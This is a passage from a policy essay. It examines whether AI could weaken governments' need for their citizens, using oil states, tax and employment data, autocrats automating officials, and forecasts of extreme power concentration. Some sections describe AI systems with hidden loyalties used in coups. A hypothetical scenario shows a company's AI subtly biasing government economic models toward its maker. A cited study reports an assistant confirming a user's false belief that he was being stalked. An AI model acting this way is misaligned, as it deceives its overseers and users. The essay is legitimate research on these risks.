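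Armies are a better test in one respect, because a state that needs millions of soldiers needs nearly every family. In 1954 the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that societies tend to be more equal when a larger share of the population has to fight. Scheve and Stasavage (2010) found that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased their top tax rates much more than other countries did. Britain gave all adult men the vote in 1918, after many men without the vote had fought in the trenches. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

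Many cases don't fit the pattern of states granting political rights in return for military service or labour. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most of those who lived in the South could not vote until 1965. The Soviet Union mobilised more than 30 million people against Germany and gave them no political freedom in return. North Korea conscripts young men for many years and depends on their labour, but gives them no political freedom either. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them to fight.

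Military service seems to have helped people most where they could already organise and where those in power feared they might. Conscripts who will be shot for complaining have little bargaining power, even if the army badly needs them.

Britain's last conscripts went home in 1963, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Both came to rely on much smaller professional armies, and neither took away anyone's vote as a result. So rights can outlast one of the needs that helped create them. But both countries still needed their citizens' work and taxes, so these cases can't show what would happen if all the needs disappeared together.

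### Schools that teach obedience

Drago and Laine treat schools as an investment in future taxpayers, but the political scientist Agustina Paglayan has found that many governments built them to teach respect for authority. Her 2021 study of 109 countries over two centuries showed that state-run primary education usually came long before democracy. In three quarters of the countries that democratised, most children already had access to primary school. Becoming a democracy made little difference on average to how many attended. Her later work found that primary schooling in Europe and Latin America tended to expand after civil wars. After a civil war in 1859, for example, Chile's government built schools in the provinces that had rebelled so that children there would learn to respect authority, rather than to reward their parents or raise productivity.

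Sultan Said would have thought it foolish to expect schooling to make people obedient. Whether it makes them obedient or rebellious probably depends on what they are taught and how they can use it afterwards. But if Paglayan is right that many rulers paid for schools to produce obedience, such rulers would still have a reason to pay for them when nobody needed educated workers. Fear of unrest might even lead them to spend more, at least until AI offered a cheaper way to keep people quiet.

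Pupils would learn to read, but they would have little protection against a government that used the classroom for propaganda. Because schooling can serve propaganda, enrolment figures are a poor measure of how much a state cares about its people. This somewhat weakens the education results in Eibl and Hertog's study, but not the fall in child mortality in Oman, since a child who survives is better off whatever the government's motives.

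### Institutions and rulers

Rulers with similar amounts of unearned money have done very different things with it. A forecast based only on a government no longer needing its people's taxes would have been right about Sultan Said and roughly right about Obiang, but wrong about Qaboos and Norway. A better forecast would also have to account for at least how democratic the country was when the money arrived and whether anyone could credibly threaten its rulers.

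Adding these conditions doesn't turn a structural account into a ranking of actors, because both conditions apply to whoever is in office. Norway's finance minister has changed many times since the 1970s, and the oil fund is still in place. The cross-country evidence therefore mostly favours more detailed structural accounts over simple ones.

Oman is harder to explain without mentioning individuals. Said and his son had the same oil, enemies and British advisers, but only his son built schools. A defender of the structural view could reply that Said ignored his incentives and lost his throne, so the situation selected a ruler who would respond to it. That fairly describes 1970, but Said's removal required a son who disagreed with him and a foreign power willing to help that son. Many neglectful rulers face no such combination, including Obiang, who has held power since 1979.

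An actor-based ranking would not have done very well either. In the summer of 1970, a list of the people most likely to take unchecked power in Oman would have had Qaboos at or near the top. He took it and kept it until his death in 2020, but he also presided over one of the fastest falls in child mortality anywhere. Someone who worries about coups and someone who worries about neglect could reasonably have disagreed about whether he was a danger.

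### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Oil states depend on other countries to buy what they produce. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations cut off nearly all of Iraq's oil exports. This severely strained the economy, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 13 years while ordinary Iraqis went hungry. Iraq's dependence on foreign buyers gave other governments some leverage over him but gave Iraqis almost none. Foreign governments would have less leverage over an economy in which AI companies mainly sold to one another and to their own government, and its citizens might have as little as Iraqis did.

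Oil states also need workers, many of them from abroad. Foreigners make up well over 80% of Qatar's population and do most of its work, yet the state reserves its most generous benefits for citizens. Governments therefore do not simply favour the people whose labour they need. The migrants have little leverage because the state can send them home and recruit others. Being needed as a group evidently does not protect people who are easy to replace individually. This is a bad sign for workers whom AI could replace, even if employers still needed some humans. The citizens' position is more hopeful, since they live well without doing most of the work. But there are only a few hundred thousand of them, and the ruling family draws its officials and much of its support from them.

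The last and most serious difference is that no oil state has ever had machines that could both pump its oil and obey orders in place of people. The shah of Iran spent much of his oil money on one of the largest armies in the region. In late 1978, strikes by oil workers stopped most of the country's exports. Huge crowds filled the streets, and soldiers began to desert. The shah left the country, and when the generals declared the army neutral in February 1979, his government fell the same day. He had not needed Iranians' taxes for years, but he had still needed Iranians to pump the oil and obey his orders.

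## How far states and firms still depend on people

The governments of rich countries rely on their people's taxes far more than the shah of Iran did. If AI ends that reliance, the change should eventually appear in figures statisticians already collect, such as workers' share of income, the sources of tax revenue and the number of people companies employ.

Labour's share of income is the most direct measure, but it is hard to interpret. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that workers received about 54% of what American businesses produced in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. (Measures that cover the whole economy tend to give a higher figure, around 60%.) But the share has fallen by only about ten points since 2000, mostly before the early 2010s, long before chatbots. Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions, the market power of large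 firms and older kinds of automation. The record low is therefore weak evidence about AI, and it is far from the eventual collapse that Restrepo's model predicts.

### Taxes and the oil-state test

The warning sign that Drago and Laine give in *The Intelligence Curse*, government accounts that come to look like an oil state's, is more specific. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives these shares of total tax revenue for 2023:

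| | Personal income tax | Social security contributions | Corporate income tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 23.7% | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| United States | 40.0% | 23.5% | 8.6% |
| Ireland | 31.1% | 15.6% | 21.5% |
| Norway | 23.0% | 22.2% | 28.8% |

Most of the rest comes from taxes on what people buy and own.

Rich countries are far from failing this test. If revenue from other taxes stayed the same, the average OECD government's corporate tax revenue would have to more than triple to reach 30% of the total, roughly the share Norway gets from oil. It would have to grow about 22-fold to reach Saudi Arabia's 75%.

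The US federal government depends even more on people. In the first ten months of fiscal 2026, about 53% of its revenue came from individual income taxes, 34% from payroll taxes and other social insurance contributions, and only 6.5% from corporate income taxes, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

Recent changes in tax revenue mostly run against Drago and Laine's prediction. US corporate tax revenue fell by $86 billion, or 24%, in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to The Fiscal Times's *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Among the 43 countries and territories with 2024 figures in the OECD's *Tax revenue context*, revenue from personal income tax rose in 33, while corporate tax revenue fell in 22 and rose in 17. Wages were recovering, but the OECD (2025) notes that governments also raised effective tax rates on labour because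 they needed to spend more.

The longer trend gives the prediction slightly more support. Corporate tax provided an average of 17.3% of tax revenue across 135 jurisdictions in 2023 (OECD, *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise*, 2026), compared with 12.3% in 2000 (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Tax revenue*, 2026). But a high corporate share can simply mean that a government has trouble taxing wages. Some of the fastest growth was in low-income countries, where corporate tax revenue rose from 0.8% of GDP to 3.1%. Colombia gets 32.4% of its tax revenue from companies, a larger share than Norway, and nobody attributes that to AI.

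Ireland is a more useful case. It is already more than halfway from the OECD average to Norway, and much of its corporate tax comes from a handful of American technology and drug companies. The Irish government has put part of the money into a savings fund and still pays for schools. Like Norway, though, Ireland was a stable democracy before the money arrived, and it still collects more than twice as much from personal income tax and social security contributions as from companies.

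The test could also miss the change it is meant to detect. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs puts companies' global investment in AI at more than $1 trillion for 2026. Companies can deduct this spending from their taxable profits, and a 2025 US law lets them deduct the cost of equipment immediately, which probably explains part of the fall in corporate tax. AI could therefore replace workers for several years while the companies behind it paid less tax.

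Personal income tax is also an imperfect measure of how much a government needs workers, because people pay it on dividends and capital gains too. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) separates withheld taxes, most of which employers deduct from pay, from other individual income and payroll taxes. Between October and April, withheld taxes grew by 3% from a year earlier and the rest grew by 11%, so the withheld share fell from about 80% of the total to 79%. A good year for share prices could easily account for that. But if this shift continued every year for a decade, the government would be relying more on owners and less on workers, even if corporate tax never rose.

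If the income that funds most welfare states falls, AI might not be the cause. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) lists shrinking working-age populations, as well as technology that could replace labour, as a source of pressure on that income. A country with fewer workers would collect less from wages even without AI.

### Jobs and layoffs

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies in the United States blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people whom US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

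The count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI. Lichtenberg points out that it misses hiring freezes, jobs that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. These are the changes that Drago and Laine expect first. A company might also blame AI for layoffs because that sounds better to investors than admitting that sales are falling.

The monthly figures also call for caution. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, a record and about 40% of all cuts announced that month, but 1,265 in October. AI did not become less able to do people's jobs between those months, so the figures must depend heavily on a few large announcements and on how companies choose to explain them.

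Estimates that don't rely on companies' explanations also find a modest effect. Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. The bank sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Goldman said in August that the effects were limited to a narrow set of industries and workers, but wrote in a late October memo that they had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

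Young workers seem to be affected first, as pyramid replacement predicts. Unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers overall. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise be.

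AI has also made companies need some people more. Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in the estimate published in June. This is a deviation from trend rather than a headcount, so subtracting layoffs from it would not give the net change in jobs. The work ends when the buildings are finished, but until then the companies most likely to become Drago and Laine's new rentiers need many electricians.

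### Work inside the AI companies

AI could also take over work at the companies that build it. Lichtenberg reports that about a quarter of American workplaces now use AI, but the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures count any use, so they don't measure how much of the work AI does.

A better measure would be how much research goes ahead without a person deciding what to try next. The volume of code that AI writes would be a poor guide too, since one engineer's decision about what to build may matter more than 100,000 lines.

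In Jackson and Kanik's model, engineers keep their high wages because people have to build the AI. If AI comes to lead most of that work, a government could lose its last large group of indispensable taxpayers, and AI companies would have fewer employees who could stop a project by refusing to work on it. AI's progress at this work may not carry over to other jobs, though. Software is unusually easy for AI to learn because a computer can quickly test whether code runs, while a hospital has no equally quick way to test whether a nurse's replacement does the job well.

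### Rulers who want to replace their officials

Tax and employment figures don't measure the kind of dependence that brought down the shah. Political scientist Seva Gunitsky and security researcher Bruce Schneier examined that dependence in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) summarises and extends their argument.

Dictators need police officers, censors, analysts and clerks, but cannot fully trust any of them. A talented general is especially dangerous, because the skills that win wars also help to organise a coup. Dictators have therefore often promoted loyal but mediocre people and put up with the bad government that results. AI offers a way out of this trade-off by letting dictators watch their subordinates more closely or do without them.

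States have already begun using AI to monitor officials and replace staff. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The head of the Russian state broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters are AI-generated, and noted approvingly that they need no salary and won't get arrested. A Russian minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. The last two are statements of ambition, and ministers often exaggerate what a new technology will do. Counts of how many soldiers, police officers and officials each state still employs would be better evidence.

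Gunitsky and Schneier think the plan may fail because somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the systems. The ruler would be replacing a large group of people he doesn't trust with a much smaller group whose work he can't judge. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who were supposed to protect emperors and ended up choosing them. An engineer who had made a deal with a rival could help him take power without using force himself, for example by delaying an alert about troops on the road to the capital by three hours.

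Russia already treats IT specialists carefully. When they began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government deferred their military service, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their employers from taxes.

Most autocracies will also have to rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will run the UAE's giant data centre in Abu Dhabi, so American law will apply to the companies behind it. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler whose police force relied on one of those models would have lost access to it during the shutdown. But rulers, including Byzantine emperors, have long deliberately hired foreign guards, partly because foreigners have fewer ties to local rivals.

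Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that states still need people to act on what surveillance finds. A camera can identify a protester, but somebody has to arrest her, and that person can be slow about it or refuse. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, identifies a problem with detection itself. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising the alarm. Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 real conspirators, and the system flags 99% of them but also 1% of everyone else. The police would get 990 conspirators mixed in with about 100,000 innocent people, many of whose relatives would now have a grievance. A stricter threshold would spare most of the innocent people but miss more conspirators.

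Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, is more pessimistic about officials who quietly resist by delaying orders or leaking documents. She expects autocrats to root them out with AI surveillance unless democracies build new legal protections. Her argument doesn't depend on AI replacing officials, since a clerk who knows that software records how long she spends on each file may do what she is told. In China, local governments found Zero Trust so threatening that they began to roll it back in 2019, which suggests both that it worked and that officials could still resist it.

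Gunitsky and Schneier give a dictator good reasons to worry, but their argument is less reassuring for his subjects. Russia's subsidised mortgages for IT workers are the kind of private reward that leaders with small coalitions hand out in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model. If a ruler came to depend on 500 engineers instead of 500,000 soldiers and clerks, he would have strong reason to make the engineers rich, but much less reason to keep clinics open in the towns where the soldiers used to live. The engineers might overthrow him, but the new ruler would depend on the same 500 people.

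### Letting a chatbot decide

People may also hand over decisions that nobody is trying to take from them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's assistant. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written "Gradual Disempowerment".

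They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't match her values. They could rarely tell from a chat log what somebody truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for these three things to happen. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings.

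The severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In one example, Claude confirmed a user's belief that a government agency was stalking him. In the other two kinds, users systematically handed over moral judgments or left many of their decisions to the AI. Each occurred in 0.01% to 0.1% of conversations. Even so, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind daily.

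About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% in software development. Some users asked Claude exactly what to send to a romantic partner and when to send it. A few later told Claude that they regretted it and that the message hadn't sounded like them. There were signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that users regretted or that did not reflect their values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot.

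In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the problem appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with the problem more often than average, so a company that trains its AI to please people in the short term might make the problem worse.

The study covers one company's assistant in one week, and the researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. Even without these limits, it would measure something different from what Kulveit and colleagues fear. A man who lets Claude write every message to his girlfriend can still vote and strike, and his government still wants his taxes. A lorry driver who has never used a chatbot would lose much of his bargaining power if driverless lorries replaced him, even though his beliefs and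 values remained his own. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish the two, describing gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive.

The two could still become connected. If millions of people asked the same few models what to think about a new tax, a small change in those models might move more votes than a newspaper could. Kunievsky modelled this kind of cheap persuasion. To find out whether it is happening, researchers would have to test whether chatbots' answers push voters in the same direction, because counting troubling conversations wouldn't show that.

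### Whether people can still push back

Voters in rich democracies can still shift power between parties, as Americans did in November 2026, when the Democrats swept the midterm elections. But this is weak evidence against the structural accounts, because both predict that voters will have influence while governments still need them. Most federal revenue then came from taxes on people's pay, and people still ran the elections. An election in a country where neither is true would be a stronger test, but no such country exists yet.

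Citizens of autocracies have fewer options, but AI also gives them some help. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that AI has become a crucial tool of repression, but finds that activists also use it to organise and to hold governments to account, and that corruption is now far harder for autocrats to hide. But exposing a corrupt minister does little good unless somebody in the country has the power to remove him.

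### Why the change could come late

Dependence on people could remain high for years and then fall quickly. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). Drago and Laine expect the same timing. Goldman expects the current market of little hiring or firing to last another year (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026). Low layoffs in 2026 are therefore weak evidence about what companies would do in a recession.

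A recession would also make the oil-state test misleading. Profits usually fall faster than wages in a downturn, and so does the corporate tax revenue that depends on them, which dropped from 3.6% of GDP in the average OECD country in 2007 to 2.7% in 2010. If companies replaced many of their workers during the next recession, the corporate share of revenue might well fall at first. The test would give a warning only when profits recovered, perhaps several years after the jobs had gone.

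A government's reliance on people in its security forces could fall even more abruptly. A government that has automated nine tenths of its riot police may still need the cooperation of the last tenth, if those officers control the armouries or give the orders. Citizens might keep most of their leverage until automation is fairly advanced and then lose it within a year or two.

National averages also do not show who gains and who loses. Displaced workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026), although the young find it harder to get hired. Labour's share of income does not separate these groups, or a cleaner's wages from an AI researcher's bonus. If a company dismisses 100 designers who earn $60,000 each and gives 12 engineers a raise of $500,000 each, its total wage bill stays the same. The government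 would probably collect more income tax, because high earners pay higher rates, but it would depend on far fewer people to pay it.

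## Probability estimates for named actors and what they leave out

Figures on taxes and jobs can show that a government needs fewer people than before, but not who would take advantage of that. Some researchers have tried to estimate this directly. The most detailed attempt is *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong user nonplus (2026). It appeared that November in the newsletter of Forethought, an organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI, and puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%.

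The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century. It also assumes that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The second assumption makes AI much more useful to a would-be dictator. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that people who fear their AI might turn on them are less likely to use it to seize power.

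The 23% is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and alignment being solved. Someone who gave the first an 80% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first happened, would multiply the three figures and get about 9%. To get an overall probability, they would then have to add the chance of the same outcome occurring without one or both of those conditions.

Heads of government are involved in more than half of this risk. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader allies with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. According to nonplus, their share is smaller because the company's own government can notice the threat growing and use its powers to end it.

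An autocrat has already dealt with most of the opposition at home, so their main obstacle is other countries. A president who works with an AI company removes the company's biggest obstacle, because the government that would normally stop it is now helping.

That partnership also makes the ranking harder to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that it accounts for 6 of the 23 percentage points. Company leaders would then be involved in 14 points of risk, the 8 they could cause alone plus these 6. Someone who remembered only the 8% would underestimate how much of the risk depends on whether companies agree to help.

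### A model made of judgements

nonplus gives wide ranges and says that they mix gut estimates with a simple model, which itself takes more detailed gut estimates as inputs. Breaking a question into parts can help, because it is easier to think about whether a government would notice a dangerous company than about who will control the future. But it doesn't remove the guesswork.

For example, a forecaster might decide that a company leader needs three things to happen: the company pulls far ahead of its rivals (40%), the government fails to intervene in time (40%), and the leader keeps control afterwards (50%). Multiplying these invented figures gives 8%. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 15%, and lowering each by ten gives under 4%. Two people could therefore disagree only mildly about every step and reach totals that differ by a factor of four.

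Each figure also has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A company that has pulled far ahead is probably harder to stop than an ordinary one, so a forecaster who pictured an ordinary company at the second step would underestimate the total probability. Long lists of routes can lead to overestimates. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in 1994 that people tend to give an event a higher total probability when they consider it in detailed pieces.

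So it would be unwise to make much of the difference between 23% and, say, 15%. The order of the routes is probably more reliable than the total, because a forecaster who is too pessimistic overall will be too pessimistic about both presidents and company leaders. But the order is still one person's judgement about events without any close precedent.

### Which actors other researchers worry about

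*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) addresses the risk from both company executives and government officials. It identifies three risk factors: AI workers loyal to the head of an institution, loyalties that are hard for anyone else to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Open loyalty to one person mostly helps someone who already runs a government or an army, whereas hidden loyalty gives the people who build the systems a chance to seize power. Exclusive access could help either group.

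This threat analysis is more structural than its title suggests, because all three factors describe a leader's situation. Of two equally ambitious presidents, the one whose AI officials follow the law has a harder time staging a coup than the one whose AI officials follow him.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, ranked actors without giving probabilities in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, autocracies with large data centres, and finally AI companies. He looked for actors with the most access to AI, the most existing political power, or a history of repression. He acknowledged that it was awkward for someone in his job to include AI companies.

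Amodei and nonplus both worry more about governments than about companies, but their agreement is weak evidence that governments are the greater danger. Amodei runs one of the companies he puts last, and people who write about this subject read one another's work. There is also no consensus on the question. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote "AI-Enabled Coups", reports in her forum post *New 80k problem profile* that some people who fear a deliberate seizure of power worry mainly about the head of an AI company, and others about a head of state.

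### What the estimate does not count

The remaining 77% includes every future in which 25 or more people are in control, however badly they treat everyone else, so it is not the chance that things go well.

Suppose 3,000 families own nearly all the AI in the world, governments answer only to them, and nobody else can vote them out or buy their way in. This is close to the hereditary aristocracy that Drago and Laine describe, but it wouldn't add to the 23%. A military council of 30 officers wouldn't count either, unless it shrank to 24 or fewer. Any threshold produces odd cases like this, and 25 is at least clear. But Hadshar notes that some researchers also worry about hundreds or thousands of people holding unchecked power, and those researchers need a different number.

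The estimate also leaves out futures in which AI systems hold the power. Assuming that alignment is solved rules out an AI revolt against its operators, but not the kind of loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues expect "without any coordinated power-seeking", where people hand so many decisions to obedient AI that no group of humans is in charge.

In the country described at the beginning of this account, successive elected governments cut the school budget, and citizens lose influence although nobody tries to take it from them. That outcome also falls into the 77% if no small group ends up in charge.

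These omissions are reasonable because nonplus's subject is extreme concentration of power, but it would be a mistake to treat 23% as the total risk that ordinary people lose their say. The definition is broader than one based on coups, because it concerns who ends up in control and not how they got there. It could therefore cover an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies, who may never need to seize anything at home.

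Other researchers define power concentration differently. Stead and Hobbs require a small group to severely disempower a majority of people and entrench the result, and the 3,000 families might well qualify under that definition. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours is about a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future, so a successful coup in one country would be only a step towards it. Because these outcomes differ, an average of the probabilities people gave for them would have no clear meaning.

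### When one change helps every actor

A ranking can also stay the same while the danger grows. In a hypothetical country, three people might try to take unchecked power. At most one can succeed, so the chance that any of them does is the sum of their individual chances. If the government then automated its security forces, and this doubled each person's chance because far fewer people could refuse an order, the total risk would double but the ranking would not change.

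| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | 3% | 6% |
| General | 1% | 2% |
| Company leader | 1% | 2% |
| Total | 5% | 10% |

The head of government still ranks first and still accounts for 60% of the risk, so the ranking is unchanged even though the country has become twice as dangerous. Readers could see the increase in the probability estimates, but they could not learn its cause from the rows.

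The ranking is still useful. If a completely trustworthy person replaced the head of government, the total would fall from 10% to 4%, while reversing the automation would lower it only to 5%. But if the successor were half as dangerous as the old leader, the total would be 7%, and reversing the automation would be better. So it matters a great deal whether the office attracts or produces leaders of the same kind, and a structural account is an attempt to find that out.

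Now suppose there is also a 4% chance that citizens lose their influence without anyone trying to take it, and that automation doubles this to 8%. The table has no row for this risk because it lists only named actors. A forecaster could easily add one, and probably should, but the probability would be hard to estimate. A coup can be identified by its date and leader, but to identify a slow loss of influence, the forecaster would first have to decide how little influence is too little.

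Real automation probably wouldn't help everyone equally. If machines that obey the president replace a general's soldiers, the general has no forces left to stage a coup with, so his probability might fall from 2% to almost zero while the president's rises above 6%. A structural change can therefore also reorder a ranking, and investigators using a list made before the change could focus on the wrong person.

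### What rankings are good for

For company leaders acting alone, nonplus gives 8% and explains why, so readers can see what they would have to dispute to reach a different number. Someone who thinks governments are too slow or too dependent on AI companies to stop one should choose a higher number. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk of gradual disempowerment "substantial", which could mean 5% or 60%, so two readers might both agree with them while holding very different estimates.

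Probability estimates can also be scored. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster who gave an 80% chance to something that then happened scores 0.04, while one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Over many questions, the forecaster with the lower average has shown better judgement.

Nobody will be able to score the 23% estimate in time to use the result, and a single outcome would say little about its accuracy anyway. But the reasoning behind it raises smaller questions that could be answered within a few years. For example, if governments can see AI companies becoming too powerful and stop them, we would expect them to do so sometimes, and forecasters could predict when. Testable predictions could also be drawn from structural accounts. Drago and Laine's suggestion about watching government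 accounts is a start, but it would need a date and a number to be testable.

A ranking is perhaps most useful for seeing which checks restrain which people. Hadshar warns in the profile for 80,000 Hours that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so. Suppose that oversight halved the estimate for company leaders from 8% to 4%, and that the other 15 percentage points all involved governments and rose by a third to 20. The total would then rise from 23% to 24%. These effects of oversight are invented, but judging whether the tradeoff was worthwhile would require some estimate for each kind of actor.

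### Three causes that feed one another

Hadshar has worked on coups, but her profile treats them as only part of the problem. She thinks power could become extremely concentrated through some combination of people seizing it, economic forces and what she calls epistemic interference, which damages the public's ability to understand what is happening and act on it.

The economic part includes governments losing their incentive to serve their citizens, as in the intelligence curse. Hadshar adds that one company or country might grow so much faster than the rest of the world that it eventually produced nearly everything. She considers this quite speculative because it requires a large and lasting lead in AI. Whoever first develops advanced space technology might also be able to claim resources beyond Earth and defend them indefinitely, though nobody knows whether being first would bring that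 advantage.

Public understanding could suffer without a conspiracy. Events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. An AI adviser might favour the company that made it because the company trained it to, or because nobody had checked it for bias. Powerful people could also hide what they were doing, or lobby each member of a legislature with a personalised campaign.

Hadshar worries most about these causes in combination. Wealth buys political influence, which makes it easier to take over an institution. Whoever takes over the institution gains more wealth and decides what everyone else hears. A confused public is then less likely to object to the wealth or the takeover.

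In a scenario she invented for the profile, an American company called Apex AI is the first to automate AI research, in 2029. Fearing that China will overtake it, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to block Apex's merger with its main rival, but the council's economic models predict that this would be disastrous, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The models run on Apex's systems, which subtly favour Apex in ways that less advanced AI can't detect. By 2035, the executives could openly take over the council but don't need to.

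This story is hard to place in a ranking of actors. The executives end up with the power, and their AI pushes steadily in that direction. But the government set up the council itself, most people support beating China, and no one ever stages a coup. A forecaster might file the story under company leaders or cooperation between companies and governments, or leave it out because it doesn't look like an attempt to seize power.

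Hadshar's scenario is also relevant to nonplus's reason for giving company leaders only 8%. A government can stop a company that is becoming too powerful only if it can see this happening, and in the scenario the government relies on tools that the company built. If that is at all likely, 8% could be too low. But a real government would probably have several suppliers, rival companies eager to expose such a company, and intelligence agencies with no reason to trust its models. In the scenario, Apex isn't stopped, although its competitors are only months behind, because it supplies the council's systems and because it and its main rival control nearly everything that officials and the public hear.

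### Elections that stop mattering

Zershaaneh Qureshi raised the obvious objection in an interview with Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025. Retired and unemployed people can vote although they aren't economically productive, and many groups fought for decades for the right to vote. Qureshi found it hard to believe that a country like the United States would take that right away just because AI did most of the work.

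Hadshar agreed that it probably wouldn't. She expects elections to continue but matter less. Political parties might use AI from large technology companies to help choose their candidates, who would then tend to approve of those companies. With nobody working, candidates would compete over who offered the largest state payments. Voters would be getting richer and have little reason to complain, while a small group of oligarchs decided on foreign policy, investment and much of what people read.

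She also expects governments to redistribute some of the wealth. This is more optimistic than Drago and Laine's prediction, but it doesn't reassure her much, because people who live on state payments, unlike workers, have no labour to withhold if the state stops paying. She is less hopeful about people in poor countries, because rich countries already give them very little of their wealth.

Whether this scenario counts towards the 23% depends on how many people end up in control. If the companies also replace most of their staff and a few insiders win the power struggles that follow, a handful of people might make the decisions that matter, and the outcome would count. It would not count if several companies and governments shared control, with hundreds of people involved, although voters might find it very hard to tell the two outcomes apart.

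Hadshar's view also has weaknesses. Her scenarios rely heavily on one of the three causes, damage to public understanding, but she says in *New 80k problem profile* that she found surprisingly little analysis of how it would happen or how serious it would be. She also gives reasons why power might stay widely distributed. Progress in AI could level off, or competitors could catch up with the leader. Voters, journalists and most of today's powerful people stand to lose if one small group takes over, so they will resist if they can tell what is happening.

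Adding more causes also makes an account harder to test. If a company leader took power because he was rich, the public was misled, and the army was automated, no one could sensibly say what percentage of the result came from each cause. Hadshar lists the relative importance of coups, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse among the things she most wishes people understood better.

Hadshar and Tom Davidson, the lead author of "AI-Enabled Coups", have a fairly narrow disagreement about how central deliberate seizures of power are. By her account, Davidson also takes wealth and public understanding seriously, but she sees more value than he does in further work on them. The importance of seizures also depends on which outcome seems worst. If the main fear is a single dictator whose peculiar values shape everything afterwards, seizures matter most, because power is unlikely to narrow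 to one person without them. Even then, Hadshar adds, the best time to intervene might be years earlier, when only a gradual weakening of the rules is visible.

### Checks that restrain several actors at once

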